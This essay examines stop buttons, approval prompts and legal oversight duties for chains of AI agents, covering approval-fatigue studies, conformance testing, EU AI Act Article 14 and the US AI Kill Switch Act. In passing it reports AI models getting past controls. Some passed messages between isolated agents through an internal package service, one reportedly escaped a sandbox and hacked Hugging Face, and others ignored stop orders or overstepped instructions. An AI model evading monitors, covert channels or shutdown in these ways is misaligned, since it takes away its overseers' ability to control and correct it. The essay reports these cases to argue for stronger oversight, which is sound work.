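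Whatever the level, the stop must operate outside the agent's reasoning. A model may misread an order to stop, lose it or decide that it does not apply. It may also interfere with the controls placed on it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how OpenAI's models got past the controls on their internet access during a security evaluation in July. The models wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

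Those agents had communicated through a service that nobody regarded as a means of communication. A stop that depends on a file or setting the agent can edit is therefore not much safer than a written instruction. OpenAI's halt avoids this problem because it works in the software that runs the model. As 日本時事新聞 notes, it also doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop into their own program. Vendors should likewise put the stop in the harness and the token issuer rather than in code that each customer writes.

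### Whether stops can work for agents at all

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt doubt that kill switches and rollbacks can cope with agents' speed, subagents and irreversible actions. The article is part of a wider argument that the AI Act's oversight rules fit poorly with systems designed to work largely without people.

Each of these difficulties has a partial answer. Automatic triggers can act when a person would be too slow, as the five-second alerts in trading do. Subagents lose their access along with their parent if the token issuer records which tokens were derived from which, although this does not stop an agent that has found a stray credential. Nobody can take back an email or recover a deleted volume that has no backup, so the objection is correct in those cases. Approvals and holding periods have to prevent such actions, and a standard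 should not describe rollback as a general remedy.

A graduated stop starts with a mild restriction and becomes stricter if the problem continues, as IBM's containment ladder does. This makes automatic triggers more practical because a false alarm costs less at the mild stage, so a monitor can slow an agent on much weaker evidence than it would need to stop it. Suppose a full stop wastes €200 of work and would prevent a loss of €4,800. It is worth triggering when the chance of a real problem exceeds 200 ÷ 4,800, or about 4%. If slowing the agent costs only €10 and prevents half the loss, it is worth doing when the chance exceeds 10 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.4%.

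But a ladder gives a misbehaving agent extra time on the lower rungs, and it is a poor control for someone in a hurry. A choice of four levels of restriction would not have helped Knight's engineers. It seems best for automatic monitors to use the ladder and for the person's button to skip it. One press would block new actions immediately, allow a fixed time for the clean-up and then revoke all the agent's access.

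### Stopping both agents

Suppose the employee approves the €4,800 payment at 14:02:00, and the bank's server is about to process it. At 14:02:10 the employee notices an email from the supplier, warning customers about invoices with a forged account number, and presses stop in vendor A's client. With the rules above, the following happens:

1. A's software, without consulting the model, refuses every further tool call from the purchasing agent. It marks the whole chain as stopped.
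2. It sends a stop with the chain's identifier to B's software. It also tells the token issuer, which reduces B's token to checking and cancelling payments.
3. B's software halts the payments agent's loop, refuses any late task from the same chain and forwards the stop to the bank.
4. The bank looks up the payment. If it has not started, the bank cancels it and marks the approval's random number as used, so that nobody can present the approval again.
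5. B's software reports what it stopped, what had already gone out and what it could not determine. A's client shows the employee this report.
6. After 30 seconds, the token issuer revokes B's token completely, whether or not B has reported.

The bank may have sent the money before the stop took effect. Instant transfers in euros reach the recipient within ten seconds, so the money could have arrived before the employee read the supplier's email. The report should then give the amount sent (€4,800), the time (14:02:04) and the account number. The employee can call the bank straight away and ask it to request the money back, though the request may fail. MCP's current rule on late responses would discard the information the employee needs for that call.

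B's software may also fail to answer. A's client should then show the transfer as "stop not confirmed", so that nobody mistakes it for "stopped". A refusal by the bank itself is the better safeguard, provided the firm or the token issuer can reach the bank without going through B. This direct route would be the most valuable addition to the protocols the two vendors already use, because it works even if B's software has gone wrong.

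Once the employee has confirmed the correct account number with the supplier, they reset the stop. The reset does not restart either agent, so the employee has to start the purchasing agent again. The agent then produces a new payment record with the correct account, and the bank asks for a new signature.

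## Testing whether people can use it

The employee was wrong to approve the forged €4,800 invoice, even though every program followed its rules. Binding does not make people think before approving a request, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Approval fatigue and automation bias both make people less likely to consider a decision carefully. Approval fatigue grows with the number of prompts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first prompt as easily as the hundredth. Prompting people less often should therefore reduce fatigue but may do little about automation bias.

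Most of the data on real use comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. At some point, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Among businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

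A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless, because if 1 request in 300 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.7% of all requests. Finding out what people miss requires planting a harmful request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

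Anthropic published these figures to support its own automatic reviewer, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command would not have harmed them, so 13.6% may underestimate how well people do when protecting their own data. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they were just as low at the start.

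Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic was more cautious about automatic review in its earlier post. It reported that the classifier behind auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and conceded that the mode is arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully.

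Auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Cursor has a similar feature, which Gomes and McPeak also justify by approval fatigue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Because a classifier may now answer an approval request, a standard approval message needs a field that records whether a person or a program answered. Without that field, an auditor would count the program's answers as human decisions.

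### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that experienced developers rarely watch an agent while it works. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. To save time on the review, some assumed the agent had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

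Two of them also found that correcting an agent midway was unreliable. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This counts a little against a standard pause message, at least for coding, because people who pause an agent may end up restarting it anyway. But the agents of mid-2025 were much weaker than today's and may have been harder to redirect.

A later and larger study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives a different picture of live supervision. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Respondents could choose several descriptions of how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve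 by default. A third had become less careful over time.

These answers are self-reported, and the 47.7% is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who caught Anthropic's planted command. The survey is more useful on what makes people pay attention. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A message could state both what kind of request it is and whether it is unexpected.

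Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee agents lose skill as well as getting tired. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that the operators of an automated plant get little practice but have to take over in the hardest cases. Similarly, someone who lets an agent write all the code gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train models on users' approvals, because hasty approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

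Their position paper reports no new experiment, and Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two are not independent. Data support the claim that attention declines within a session. A lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents is plausible, but nobody has yet followed them long enough to show it.

### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. Their software warns a doctor who prescribes a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. In medicine, overriding an alert means prescribing the drug anyway, which corresponds to approving an agent's request. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

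Later reviews found similar override rates, but also that doctors were often right to override because the alert was irrelevant. Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues' *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covered 23 studies, with override rates from 46% to 96%. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides to be appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate, like a high approval rate for agents, may therefore reflect the quality of the prompts more than the people answering them.

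Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same drug information. Doctors accepted 29% of the alerts at the hospital that sorted them into tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software made doctors cancel one of the two drugs before they could continue. The difference for those alerts is therefore little evidence that tiering made doctors pay more attention.

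### Sixty requests an hour

Suppose the employee supervises several agents that together send 60 approval requests an hour, and spends 20 seconds on each. This takes 20 minutes of every hour. Suppose also that 1 request in 300 is harmful and the employee catches 30% of those. These rates are only illustrative. In a 40-hour week:

- requests: 60 × 40 = 2,400
- harmful requests: 2,400 ÷ 300 = 8
- harmful requests that pass: 8 × (1 − 0.3) = 5.6

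At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, 6.9 of the 8 would pass.

Now suppose the firm asks only about the riskiest tenth of actions and lets the rest run. The employee gets 6 requests an hour, which take 2 minutes. If the sorting puts a share *s* of the harmful actions in the riskiest tenth, and the employee catches a share *c* of those, then 8 × (1 − *s* × *c*) harmful actions pass. This is fewer than before only if *s* × *c* is above 0.3.

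| What the firm asks about | *s* | *c* | Harmful actions that pass each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 30% | 5.6 |
| Riskiest tenth, with no change in attention | 100% | 30% | 5.6 |
| Riskiest tenth, with twice the catch rate | 100% | 60% | 3.2 |
| The same, but the sorting misses a quarter of the harmful actions | 75% | 60% | 4.4 |
| The same, but the sorting misses most of them | 40% | 60% | 6.1 |

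The second row matters most because it shows that fewer prompts save the employee 18 minutes an hour but prevent no additional harm unless the employee uses some of that time to look more closely. In the last row, the firm is worse off than when it asked about everything, even though the employee is twice as good at catching what appears on the screen.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

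The closest test of that second row is not very encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

One group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and passed on only 10, including all 7 that overreached. Even with this perfect sorting, the group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. Its members saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group. They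 chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a vendor's customer satisfaction survey would not have revealed these differences in blocking.

Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes cause little fatigue, and nobody lost real money. The study therefore can't show what happens after 500 prompts, when showing fewer might help more. But it does suggest that people who get fewer prompts won't automatically examine them more closely.

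The content of a prompt may matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four approval screens and collected 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

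| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

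People shown the exact inputs, which binding guarantees, still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests. Most of the further improvement came from also showing them the restriction and the history. It is uncertain whether rearranging those facts helped, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since people also refused more harmless requests.

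Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, far more than in normal work. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur. In Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues' *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), people who searched cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People overseeing agents could likewise miss a larger share of harmful requests when those are rare, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic.

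Fuller screens also take time. At 33.2 seconds each, 60 requests an hour would take about 33 minutes, while 6 would take just over 3. The time saved by sending fewer requests may be best spent on showing a fuller screen for each one.

### What a common format could improve

Many prompts give users too little information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

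A standard could require a plain description of the action's effect, plus fields for the size of the possible loss, whether the action can be undone, and by when. For the forged invoice, the most useful line would have been "first payment to this account", which the bank or the firm's accounting software could supply. That line would have given the employee a reason to check.

Risk and reversibility fields would also help software decide which requests need a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage filter that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. According to the paper, coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

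Without such fields, the client has to infer a tool's consequences. Yan built a classifier that did this from the tool's name, description and input format. With a rule against one category of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. An honest declaration by the service that executes the action should be more accurate. The agent must not fill in these fields, because an attacker who controlled it could label a deletion as harmless.

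Another option is to group related requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with a whole plan. But they may reject a plan over taste or method rather than danger. Grouping can also hide a risky request among routine ones. If an agent is about to send 60 emails, one approval could cover the 59 that go to existing customers, but the one that sends an attachment to an unknown address should appear separately.

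Salerno and colleagues also suggest that people should be able to refuse either a single action or the whole approach. If the reply is only "no", an agent refused permission to delete a volume with one command could reasonably try another. Distinguishing the two kinds of refusal would require one extra field in the reply.

### What a common format could make worse

Once every client can display an approval request, a service can send one with almost no effort. A service that might be blamed for a mistake has good reason to ask each time, because a customer who approves takes on some of the blame. The €4,800 payment could produce three prompts: one from A's client before it delegates the transfer, one from B's client before it calls the bank, and one from the bank. If the employee's 60 requests came from 20 such payments, a rule that the bank's prompt replaces the other two would cut them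 to 20, and every payment would still be checked.

A standard that required approval for every action would be even worse. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic advises policymakers against this requirement because it adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, but its argument fits the evidence from hospitals.

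A uniform look could also spread one bad habit across every product. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell's *Trained to Accept?* (2010) varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they were used to clicking through such agreements. If every agent used the same box with the same green button, an employee who got used to approving harmless calendar requests might approve a bank transfer out of habit.

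### Whether a familiar signal helps

Supporters of a common design reply that people recognise a familiar signal faster. This is plausible for a stop control, because people use it too rarely to start ignoring it. The argument is weaker for approval prompts, which people may see hundreds of times a week. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues' *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) used brain scans to measure people's response to repeated security warnings. The response fell with repetition, but fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

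No published study of agents appears to have tested whether a shared signal helps people respond faster. The experiments by Yan, Anthropic, and Hossain and colleagues each used a single test environment, so no participant had to carry a habit from one vendor's product to another's. A fairly simple experiment could teach people to stop an agent in one client and then present them with an emergency in a second client, where half would find the same control and half a different one. Comparing how quickly each group stopped the agent, and how many people in each pressed the wrong control, would show how much a common control helps.

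Until then, the safest course is to treat the two designs separately. A standard could fix the stop control's appearance and position but let vendors design the approval screen, requiring only that it show certain facts.

### A conformance test

A conformance test is a repeatable check of whether a product does what a standard requires. For override, a tester could connect the two vendors' agents to a simulated bank and mail service, which would record the time of every action by their own clock. A person would supervise through vendor A's client. At a random moment something would go wrong, and the person would have to deal with it.

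| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the moment the person presses stop to the last action that any service carries out | The time the person took to notice the problem |
| Actions after the stop | A count from the services' logs, including delegated agents and queued messages | How much harm each action does |
| Harmful requests caught | The share of planted harmful requests that people refuse, alongside the share of harmless ones they refuse | Harmful actions for which no request appears |
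| State after recovery | A comparison of payments, bookings and permissions with what they should be | Effects outside the test system, such as an email that someone has read |

An average time to halt would hide the worst cases. An average of successful stops would leave out the automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI in September 2026, so a test must report failures separately. The test also needs many trials, because a stop that works 100 times out of 100 could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

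The count of later actions has to come from the services, because a faulty agent may also keep faulty logs. Testers should break the count down by type of action. They should also repeat the trial with one agent disconnected, to see whether the client reports "stop not confirmed" or wrongly reports success.

The catch rate is the hardest to measure. At a realistic 1 harmful request in 300, a test with 100 planted requests would need 30,000 requests in total, or 500 hours of review at 60 an hour. Even then, a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of about 9 points either way, too wide to separate two similar products. Anthropic avoided long review sessions by planting one request per tester, but it needed 1,053 testers. A test with more frequent harmful requests would take less time but would overstate every product's catch rate. The share of harmless requests refused should be reported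 with the catch rate, because people who refused everything would catch 100% of the harmful requests.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that researchers have often tested recovery only in environments they can reset. Resetting a simulated bank can restore every balance, but after a real payment the supplier may already have spent the money. The test should at least check that the invoice was paid no more than once, that no unused approval remains valid and that neither agent restarts by itself.

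Software can repeat most of the first, second and fourth measures on every new version of a product, so a standard could set pass marks for them. A pass mark for the catch rate would be premature, because the rate depends heavily on who the testers are and how obvious the planted requests look. Vendors could instead publish the result with the details of the study. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and warns that poor designs can create an illusion of control. A product could pass all the machine checks and still create that illusion, so records of real incidents have to supplement the test.

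Firms can also measure attention in daily work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among real requests, so that a missed one can trigger a break or a change of task. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. People may also learn to recognise the planted requests without getting better at spotting real errors. Some people will approve a planted payment, so the bank must recognise it as a test and refuse it even if the signature is valid.

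## Meeting legal duties in Europe and the United States

Firms can use planted requests to test how well their staff oversee agents, but the law requires only some firms to oversee them at all. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act lists what people must be able to do with a high-risk AI system, including stopping it. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Legislators there are instead working to let a government order a company to shut down a whole model.

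### Which agents Article 14 covers

The AI Act does not define agents. It classifies AI systems mainly by their use, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* applies this classification to the common kinds of agent. An agent that screens CVs and ranks job candidates is high-risk, but one that matches invoices to orders and triggers payments is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Coding, sales, research and customer service agents are usually not high-risk either.

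Article 14 therefore probably doesn't oblige either vendor to give the employee with the €4,800 invoice a stop button. That could change if the firm used the purchasing agent, for example, to score self-employed customers before offering them credit. Under Article 25 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a firm that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes on its maker's duties. Vendors of general-purpose agents can't foresee every such use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises them to design for the strictest category they can foresee, or to exclude high-risk uses in the contract and block them technically.

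Data protection law covers many more agents, because most of them handle personal data. The paper summarises guidance published by Spain's data protection authority in February 2026, under which an agent should have human oversight if it combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. A purchasing agent that reads invoices from strangers, has access to bank details and pays self-employed suppliers combines all three. The guidance would therefore call for oversight where Article 14 does not, although it doesn't prescribe a stop message.

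The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to many agents sold as software, but it deals with cybersecurity. According to the paper, no EU law requires in advance that an agent outside the high-risk category be safe in normal use.

### Provider and deployer

Suppose the same firm uses a recruitment agent from vendor A to screen 200 applicants. The agent ranks them and passes the rejection letters to a mail agent from vendor B. Vendor A is the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

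The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026, requires the system to be designed, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Vendor A can build the oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the firm to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the firm must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform vendor A and the authorities.

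Vendor B's legal duties are less clear. A mail agent is probably not high-risk in itself, so Article 14 doesn't bind B directly. If vendor A builds B's agent into its product, Article 25 requires a written agreement that gives A the technical access it needs to comply, and that agreement could oblige B to honour a stop. But if the firm connects the two agents itself, or A's agent finds B's while running, there may be no such agreement, and the legal duty to provide a stop might not extend to B.

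The division of duties can also put too much responsibility on the human overseer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. A recruiter who has to approve 200 rejections in one afternoon is in roughly that position.

### The five abilities in Article 14

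Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For example, the recruiter would need to know that the agent reads foreign qualifications poorly, and to notice if it had rejected every applicant from one college. Vendor A's software can report each ranking as it happens, but the recruiter learns about the problem with foreign qualifications only if Vendor A has tested for it and documented it.

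Human overseers must be able to *remain aware* of automation bias. This is a modest demand because someone can know about the bias and still approve requests too readily. An on-screen warning might satisfy the wording without changing any decisions. Spain's AI supervisory agency may expect more. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) lists "forced error" among its awareness measures, which sounds similar to planting errors among real requests.

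The people overseeing an agent must be able to interpret its output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant a score of 62, the recruiter has to know whether the applicant meets 62% of the job's requirements or whether the score is a position relative to the other applicants.

Under the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter, for example, can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist but can't unsend the rejection letter. Holding the letters for a day would make the decision reversible in practice. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action beforehand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* interprets it as leaving the provider's risk assessment to determine when prior approval is necessary. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards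 is not enough, and the system needs confirmation prompts, an undo function where possible, or limits on autonomy that the deployer can adjust.

Finally, they must be able to *intervene or interrupt* the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state. For the recruitment agent, it might mean that no more letters go out, every application is intact and the records show who has already received a rejection. Cutting off the agent's access immediately could leave 40 people marked as rejected but never told. A controlled stop with a time limit, like category 1 for machines, fits the wording better.

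*AI Agents Under EU Law* also proposes a milder intervention. If the recruiter holds one rejection for review, the software should suspend only the work that depends on that rejection and continue with the rest. This would make people less reluctant to intervene, and a protocol could support it if each action listed the earlier actions it depends on. Partial suspension suits a doubt about one applicant but would be the wrong response to a stop button, because the person pressing it may not yet know which actions are faulty.

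Protocol messages can support each of these abilities but can't provide any of them completely.

| Article 14(4) | What common messages could carry | What no message can supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | The agent's status, its log of actions and the agents it has delegated to | Tests that reveal the system's limits, and a person with time to watch |
| (b) Stay aware of over-reliance | A label on unverified claims, and a record of whether a person or a program answered | A person who thinks before approving |
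| (c) Interpret the output | The meaning of a score, and the effect of an action in plain words | Knowledge of the job or the field |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | A refusal, a correction, or an order to undo earlier steps | The authority to say no at work, and the reversal of something nobody can undo |
| (e) Intervene or stop | A stop that passes from agent to agent, and a report of what had already happened | A safe state that engineers have worked out for this system |

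A vendor could therefore implement an override protocol perfectly and still breach Article 14. It could also comply without one, since the article doesn't require a common message. Common messages would help most with clause (e) in a chain like this one, where A has to stop letters that B's agent is about to send.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police and border uses. An approval format for such systems would need space for two signatures. The client should also hide the first person's answer until the second has decided, to keep the checks separate.

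### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the Official Journal published the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the changes. The law firm Cuatrecasas' bulletin *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out the new schedule. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment agent, must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products that already have EU safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028.

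The Commission had proposed to set the start date for the duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. Vendors can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again.

Older products get an exemption. If vendor A lawfully sells at least one copy of a type and model before the date, it can keep selling it afterwards, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Agents change often, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few releases. Until then, a vendor might hesitate to add a new stop mechanism in case the change counts as significant. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

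The Omnibus treats machinery separately. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules. An agent that controls a factory robot would then fall under rules that already cover emergency stops.

### How a harmonised standard helps

Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system, but a harmonised standard could. This is a European standard that the Commission has requested from the European standards bodies and then cited in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*. Suppose such a standard required the recruitment agent to stop within five seconds, and tests showed that it stops in three. The authorities would have to presume that vendor A meets that part of Article 14, and anyone who disagreed would have to show why. Without the standard, A would itself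 have to show that three seconds is fast enough.

Following the standard is voluntary, and the presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If the standard covered single agents but not delegation, A could not rely on the presumption for the letters that B's agent sends.

A common standard would also help because several authorities will enforce the Act. Orrick explains that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities will supervise many others. Without a common standard, these authorities could disagree about whether the same stop button complies with the Act.

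The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). As of early 2026 it was still a working draft and had not entered public enquiry, when outsiders can read and comment on the text. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives a completion target of the fourth quarter of 2026. To save time, the European standards bodies decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. Even then, the Commission must assess and cite the standard before any presumption of conformity exists.

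The working drafts are confidential, so people designing an open override protocol can't check whether its messages fit the coming European requirements until the drafts go out for public enquiry.

The international guide ISO/IEC 42105 was further along and had already reached its draft ballot. But it only gives advice, so nobody can test a product against it, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. An international standard can provide that presumption if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it. The draft on AI logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, is taking that route. An override protocol could do the same, or a European standard could refer to the protocol. Either way, the protocol would need testable requirements, and the process would involve the European committees, whose membership is a separate problem.

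### Why chains of agents are harder

*AI Agents Under EU Law* starts from the rule that oversight must be commensurate with risk and autonomy, and finds that nobody has a validated method for judging oversight along a chain. To show that its oversight meets the rule, a provider has to measure how the system behaves. This is already hard for a language model with a single task, because benchmarks fit real work poorly and evaluators often rely on another model as the judge, with known biases. It is harder still with several agents. The same tool may return different results, the agents vary from run to run, and other researchers often can't reproduce the findings. People writing a standard therefore have little to build on, and providers can't buy the tests they would need.

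The paper adds that the drafts don't cover agents delegating to other agents, accumulating memory across sessions, or discovering new tools while running. It argues that instructions to the model can't fill this gap, because the model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training text or by being rewarded for evasion during training.

The paper concludes from this that a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. In April 2026, it described this as the current legal position. The Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk requirements, so the conclusion now concerns the law from December 2027.

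The argument is convincing for questions such as how many of the recruitment agent's decisions a person should review once other agents act on its rankings. It applies much less to stopping, because a tester can count the letters B's mail service sends after someone presses stop without predicting what an agent will do. Standards bodies could therefore specify and test the stop for a chain now, and wait for better evidence before deciding what proportion of decisions people should review. That would satisfy part of clause (e) and almost none of clauses (a) to (c).

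### Shutdown orders from the state

Article 14 gives power to people inside the organisation that uses a system, whereas a government shutdown order goes to the company that controls a model and may affect every customer who depends on it. The EU has a limited version of this shutdown power under Article 93 of the AI Act. The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The article covers what companies offer on the market and doesn't require a technical switch.

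In the United States, the main federal proposal is House bill H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill's sponsors say that in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol model escaped its test sandbox and then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, also reports that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models over their hacking capabilities. Both accounts come from the bill's sponsors, but this one suggests that the government can already force a shutdown in some circumstances, without a procedure designed for it.

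### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill would cover an AI system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and the company and its affiliates earn at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial services would be exempt. Vendor B, which has a small payments product built on another company's model, would almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold, but its model supplier might not.

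Within 90 days, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme that starts with slowing a model or disabling one capability. Customers could also move to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would be much less disruptive than losing it.

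CISA would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, so the binding rules could arrive three months before the standards that might explain how to follow them.

The government could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One supporter quoted in the press release says the emergency power would cover systems that pose a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but the text mentions credible risk only in the graduated scheme that the rules might include.

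The definition of an incident is broad in some ways. It includes unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with an order to shut down, and concealment from a monitoring system. It also includes "loss of control", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This last category requires no minimum harm. A lawyer could argue that the PocketOS deletion qualifies, but a national shutdown would be far too severe a response, and the bill requires orders to be proportionate.

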